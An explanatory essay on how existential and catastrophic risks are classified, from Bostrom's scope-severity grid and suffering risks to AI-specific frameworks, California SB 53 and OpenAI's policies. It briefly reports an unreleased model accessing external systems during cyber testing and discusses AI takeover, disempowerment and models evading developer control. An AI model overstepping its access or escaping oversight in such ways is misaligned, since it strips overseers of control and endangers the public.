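Bostrom did not explore the "hellish" column beyond the edge of the grid. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor took up the subject in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They object that people debating the future tend to consider only extinction or utopia. There are also suffering risks, or s-risks, in which humanity survives and spreads suffering through space, or dies out and leaves behind artificial intelligence that does the same.

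Max Daniel introduced s-risks to effective altruists in a talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He used Bostrom's two axes and presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. An s-risk can exceed extinction in both scope and severity, because it can create far more beings than would otherwise have existed and give them lives worse than non-existence, whereas extinction prevents lives that would have been good. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that powerful beings inflict on purpose, and suffering from natural processes that nobody controls.

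Some s-risks are probably not existential risks. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, on the Alignment Forum, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish say that s-risks fit Bostrom's 2002 definition because they threaten to curtail the potential of intelligent life. That is true of a future consisting mostly of torment. But a civilization of 10^20 happy people might also keep 10^15 beings in misery. The victims would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by thousands to one, yet make up only about one in 100,000 of the population. On Bostrom's assumptions, the civilization would have lost hardly any of its potential, and it would count as an OK outcome under maxipok.

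People who give suffering much more weight than happiness will reject that verdict and may doubt that extinction belongs at the top. Greaves notes that such views are less likely to imply that premature extinction is bad. Some people reach a similar conclusion without that weighting, because they think humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. If humanity survives, the long future might be happy or miserable, and preventing extinction makes both more likely. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that decision theories sensitive to risk may therefore not favour preventing extinction. As an invented example, suppose survival brings a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value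 of survival is 20. A cautious rule might start from the worst case and add the possible gain of 200, weighted by the square of its 60% probability, which gives −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28. By that rule extinction is preferable, even though the happy future is more likely than the miserable one.

Greaves describes a different case that the marked cell leaves out. This century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose whole lives are torture, more than the expected number of people from 2200 onwards. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction, but the damage is not permanent in the ordinary sense because the generations after 2200 have as good a future as before. Greaves is willing to exclude the case because it is unrealistic and the real threats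 would depress welfare for the rest of history. That is a reason to keep the definition focused, but the sadist's century would still be at least as bad as extinction.

### Who decides what counts as a loss?

Bostrom admits that two of his four classes of existential catastrophe involve value judgements by definition, since calling a future "flawed" or "ruined" requires a standard for good futures. He replies that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, and that if so, we should preserve humanity's ability to recognize value and steer towards it. This means preventing existential catastrophes now and working out the best use of the future later.

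Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), argue that the usual definitions of existential risk assume the values of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism (maximizing the sum of well-being), longtermism and transhumanism (the view that there is value in humans becoming more than human). Their best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme classes this future as permanent stagnation, and so puts it in the same cell as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this absurd.

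Cremer and Kemp also doubt that keeping options open is neutral. A transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see faster progress as the threat. Ord has the same problem. He also wants to make humanity safe first and reflect on its goals afterwards, but it is hard to know that our potential is safe before deciding what it is. Cremer and Kemp concede that some cases are easy, since an asteroid strike would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants. But Bostrom wants to preserve a humanity with great powers as well as wisdom, and someone who values a simple life has no obvious reason to want the powers.

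Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that these values are rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and another in which 90% of 760 transhumanists were men. These figures show that few people hold all of these values, but a person can fear extinction without holding any of them. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction and that unpopularity does not make a view false, but they argue that a small group should not settle such questions for everyone.

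The 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* repeats that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". It proposes that scientists study how global catastrophes happen and what could cause human extinction, while philosophers separately study whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are better than others. This division would also prevent a common mistake in the press, which reports Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction.

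Greaves considers a similar proposal, suggested to her by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for a definition free of evaluative terms. She notes that nobody has produced one that covers more than extinction. A purely factual definition would let people agree on which events count while disagreeing about how bad they are. An evaluative definition does the reverse, and she sees no clear advantage either way. She proposes keeping the evaluative concept and letting scientists study particular events that may fall under it, such as a permanent dictatorship.

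In practice this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want. A researcher can estimate the chance that one government will rule the world for a thousand years without deciding how bad that would be. Someone makes a value judgment when they choose to study that scenario rather than a billion years of peaceful stagnation. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories condemn, which would include the thousand-year dictatorship and probably exclude the stagnation.

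### Futures between OK and catastrophic

Maxipok sorts all futures into two groups, and some people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future now think this is a mistake. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that improving futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring its survival. MacAskill and Guive Assadi then argued against maxipok directly in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

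Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make civilization more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% for as long as it lasts. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action x into two parts:

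overall gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscript b means doing nothing. If K_b is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value by preventing extinction and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, for a net change of −4. But a 5% loss is not "drastic", so it does not count as an existential catastrophe, and the government is still the better choice under maxipok.

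Bostrom anticipated some of this, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously in value. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, since an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

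Another defense of the division is that value has a ceiling. A happy, free and peaceful society of 100 billion people may already be nearly as good as a future can get, so most surviving civilizations would end up close to that ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi reply that suffering does not seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims is much worse. If good stops adding up after one of the roughly 10^22 reachable star systems but bad does not, even a tiny chance of hell in every system makes humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would undermine maxipok.

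The best use of resources could also be thousands of times better than ordinary good uses. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but say that it would not be enough, because different groups may divide up space. If those who use it best control 40% of the resources, the future will have roughly 40% of the value it could have had. Small changes in the shares would then matter a great deal without being existential catastrophes.

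Changes short of extinction matter only if they last. If they all fade with time, the sensible goal is to keep civilization going, which is narrower than maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi think that lasting effects are at least as likely this century as extinction, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and star systems may be easy to defend once someone holds them. They propose focusing on "grand challenges" instead of existential risk, meaning events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

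A commenter in a January 2026 forum discussion titled *Against Maxipok* replies that most lasting arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been. They would then already count as existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would try to prevent them. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses it well and one that does not.

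MacAskill lends this reply some support in his own essays, where he argues that the best future is a narrow target that humanity could easily miss. But if humanity is likely to miss it anyway, settling permanently for a mediocre future takes away little that we had reason to expect. Settling would be a catastrophe compared with the best possible future, though it might not be one by Greaves's test, which measures the loss against expected value.

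## How are the grid and the definition used to describe risks from AI?

AI was among Bostrom's examples from the start. His 2002 paper lists ways in which intelligent life could suddenly go extinct, including a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far more intelligent than people whose makers give it the wrong goal by mistake. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked the risks roughly by probability, though only as a basis for discussion, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

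The same paper describes AI catastrophes that people might survive. A small group could control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and permanently impose the group's peculiar values on the world. This could happen without any malfunction, because the superintelligence would be doing what the group wanted.

Bostrom's 2013 example of a flawed realization is a rich future run by machines without consciousness. Such a future might not look like a disaster, because the economy could keep growing and science could keep advancing. If the machines were conscious, it might not count as an existential catastrophe. According to an FAQ from the Future of Humanity Institute, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it might be if their quality of life were far worse. Two futures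 could therefore look identical from outside but be classified differently, with only one in the grid's cell marked X, because of what the machines experience.

### The grid in an AI safety textbook

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, reproduces the 2013 grid with all its levels of scope and severity. The chapter then sorts its own AI examples into three broader groups.

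| Group | What defines it | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and local | The harm stays with particular people or communities | A self-driving car crash, biased hiring software, a regional power cut |
| Catastrophic | The harm reaches about 10% of the world's population, but recovery is possible | Mass unemployment, surveillance of hundreds of millions of people |
| Existential | Humanity can never recover its full potential | Extinction, permanent disempowerment, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove |

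The 10% marker is not part of Bostrom's grid. It equals more than 800 million people, but it counts everyone affected, not only those killed, so it is not directly comparable with the 2008 book's threshold of 10 million deaths. Some of the chapter's examples may fall short of the 10% marker. For example, an attack that crippled one country's financial system would directly affect a tenth of humanity only if that country were India or China.

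The marker also measures only scope. An irritating change to an app with a billion users would meet it, although Grey and Segerie clearly have serious harm in mind. Anyone who uses the marker therefore still needs to assess severity, the grid's other axis.

Their hardest case to place is the "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. In this scenario, AI becomes better than people at everything that gave their lives meaning, leaving them safe and comfortable but without direction. If this lasted forever, its scope would be pan-generational. Whether its severity is endurable or crushing depends on how much a purpose is worth. *Brave New World* is hard to place for the same reason.

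### Real events on the grid

A fatal crash of a self-driving car is personal in scope and crushing in severity, like the ordinary car crash in Bostrom's grid. A fake video from 2022 that showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering is harder to place. Its scope is local because it targeted one country, but its severity depends on whether we judge what the video did or what it could have done if soldiers had believed it.

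A 2026 case raises the same difficulty. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident is local, since the owners of those systems are a distinct group, and its severity depends on what the model did once it had access. But OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause makes most sense if the incident was a warning about more capable models. The risk from those models is a different one and may belong several rows higher in the grid.

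Earlier that month, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, applies that label to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The grid classifies outcomes, and such a capability could lead to several. Someone could use it to black out a city, which might be local and endurable, or to break into military systems and start a war. The capability therefore has to be placed in a range of cells, with a different probability for each.

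### What the grid leaves out

If an engineered virus kills everyone, the outcome belongs in the top right cell whether a terrorist designed the virus with AI or an AI system released it while pursuing its own goal. Preventing these two cases requires different work, so Grey and Segerie sort causes separately into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks that arise as AI spreads through society.

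Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, and whether one system or several interacting systems cause it. None of these dimensions measures how bad the outcome is. The dimensions are more useful than the grid for choosing safeguards, since checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist but will not prevent an accident.

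Ord uses the term "existential risk factors" for causes that matter mainly because they make other disasters more likely. His standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead to the use of weapons that would. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply the idea to AI that already exists or is close to being built. They argue that even without a machine as intelligent as a person, competition over AI could discourage countries from cooperating, weaken safety precautions and increase the chance of armed conflict.

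The grid can greatly understate the importance of a risk factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-generated propaganda does a country endurable harm, which the grid classes as local and endurable, and also raises the chance of nuclear war by a tenth of a percentage point. If one such war in ten would permanently destroy civilization, the propaganda adds one in 10,000 to existential risk.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas make a general version of this objection. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note, they want researchers to study vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and the number of people living in them is part of the exposure. A moderate earthquake can kill more people than a strong one if it hits weaker buildings. Likewise, a fairly limited AI system could do enormous damage to a society that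 depended on it and had no backup. The grid shows the damage but not which of these conditions people could change.

### Can many small harms become an existential catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

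Her mechanism has four steps. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in one AI model. It spreads to systems that depend on that model. The effects then reinforce one another, as when governments expand surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold beyond which even a small shock can change it abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. In this scenario, fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not appeared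 in large numbers. A healthy society might survive any one of these problems, but in the scenario each makes the others harder to repair.

People usually separate AI's social risks from its existential risks by scope and severity, and Kasirzadeh objects that this hides how social risks can lead to existential ones. Her scenario shows the danger of judging whether a harm matters for humanity's survival by the cell it occupies now. It doesn't show that the grid is wrong, since the final collapse would still belong in the top right cell.

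The argument's last step is its weakest. Mistrust, unemployment and cyberattacks could plausibly bring down governments, but it is less clear why the survivors could never rebuild. The argument needs a separate reason why the collapse would be permanent, such as the exhaustion of easily mined fuels that Bostrom described in 2002.

Accumulation also creates a problem for definitions based on whether an *event* destroys most of humanity's prospects. Suppose ten disruptions each remove 9% of the remaining expected value, and extinction is worth 0. Together they remove about 61% of the original expected value (1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 0.61), but no single disruption comes close to the threshold in Greaves's test with α at 50%. The loss meets that threshold only if we treat the whole sequence as one event. That seems reasonable, but it means there may be no single moment when the catastrophe occurs.

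### Three descriptors instead of one scale

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki proposed describing the state of humanity with three separate quantities. The first is biological survival. The second is civilizational capacity, meaning the institutions, technology and organization that a civilization needs. The third is human agency, meaning people's practical ability to influence important decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Their permanent endpoints are, respectively, extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

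They do not combine the three into a score, because the number of deaths would be a poor measure of all of them. A disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors able to rebuild. A large, healthy population could also hand over so many decisions to AI that it lost control of its future, with no realistic way to regain it.

Irreversibility is not a fourth descriptor. Two societies may look equally damaged today while only one of them can recover, so a description of the present cannot settle whether a loss is permanent. Nor does failure to recover by a particular date. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanence as a separate claim about why every realistic route back has closed, and put the uncertainty into a probability:

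P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E means reaching at least one of the three endpoints, C is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. The last term in the expression covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, which need not involve such a catastrophe.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 90%. Catastrophes then contribute 1% to existential risk. If there is also a 2% chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe, the total risk is 3%, and two thirds of it comes from futures in which no catastrophe occurs.

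The formula also shows why Q can mislead on its own. Suppose better safeguards mostly prevent the milder catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 4%, and the chance of a permanent one falls from 1% to 0.8%. The total risk falls to 2.8%, but Q also falls, from 90% to 80%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average. Someone who looked only at Q would conclude that the safeguards had made recovery less likely.

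The scheme clearly classifies comfortable disempowerment, in which people live well but control nothing. This outcome is hard to place on the grid because the grid's severity axis measures quality of life. The three descriptors also require anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe to specify what humanity would lose.

But the scheme cannot be used to compare a threat to humanity with a car crash or a recession, and such comparisons were one of the grid's main uses. It also does not rank the endpoints, and its 0-to-1 score for agency is not calibrated. None of its three descriptors measures well-being, so a civilization could score highly on all of them and still keep vast numbers of artificial minds in misery, which is a suffering risk. The scheme might also miss a free and capable society that permanently stopped developing, which Bostrom would class as permanent stagnation.

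Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that they count the end of *Homo sapiens* as existential on the assumption that it would end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. Anyone who thinks human descendants or machines could carry on that future would have to revise the classification and say what counts as continuity.

### How laws and companies set the threshold

Governments and companies need thresholds they can apply, so they tend to measure risks by deaths and financial damage. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" by the number of people killed or seriously injured or by the cost of the damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts similar figures to comply with the law, and notes that the company's Preparedness Framework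 may define catastrophic risk differently.

| Text | Term | Size of harm | Must it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses | No |
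| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order | No |

The 2008 book's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 people. An accident that killed 51 people in one town would count as local and crushing on the grid. A low threshold makes sense in a law meant to prevent disasters, and most sudden causes of extinction would pass it long before everyone had died.

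The law also requires the model to do something specific, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Because the law requires a single incident, it also excludes most of what happens in Kasirzadeh's scenario. People could lose control of their future through thousands of small decisions, even if no single decision caused a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense.

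OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to using permanence as a criterion. The company closely tracks a dangerous capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden attack therefore meets this criterion even if the victims can later rebuild, while a slow harm meets it only if no feasible measure could remedy it. Gradual disempowerment might meet it once it was nearly complete, but at each earlier stage people could still reverse it. The company would also have to find a way to measure the capability behind it.

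This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another. European rules refer to permanence more directly. Chin reports that material for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features used to select systemic risks. This is one consideration among several, whereas Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe excludes any loss that humanity can reverse.

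### When "existential" becomes "extinction"

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The word "extinction" suited a statement that needed wide support, because everyone understands it and people can agree that extinction would be terrible without first agreeing on what makes a future good.

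But the statement names only one kind of existential catastrophe, so it is not a summary of existential risk as a whole. Taken literally, it does not cover a permanent dictatorship that controls the first superintelligence, or a world in which people live comfortably but have lost all influence over AI.

They may also judge the evidence wrongly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so if a disaster destroyed global institutions, something further would still have to kill every survivor. This is a good objection to many extinction scenarios, but not to permanent disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die. Conversely, evidence that people are losing control of AI does not show that AI will kill them.

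Measuring extinction risk instead of existential risk can change which policy looks safer. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example prevents extinction by bioweapons. If it also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by more than it lowered the chance of extinction, existential risk would rise even though extinction risk fell.
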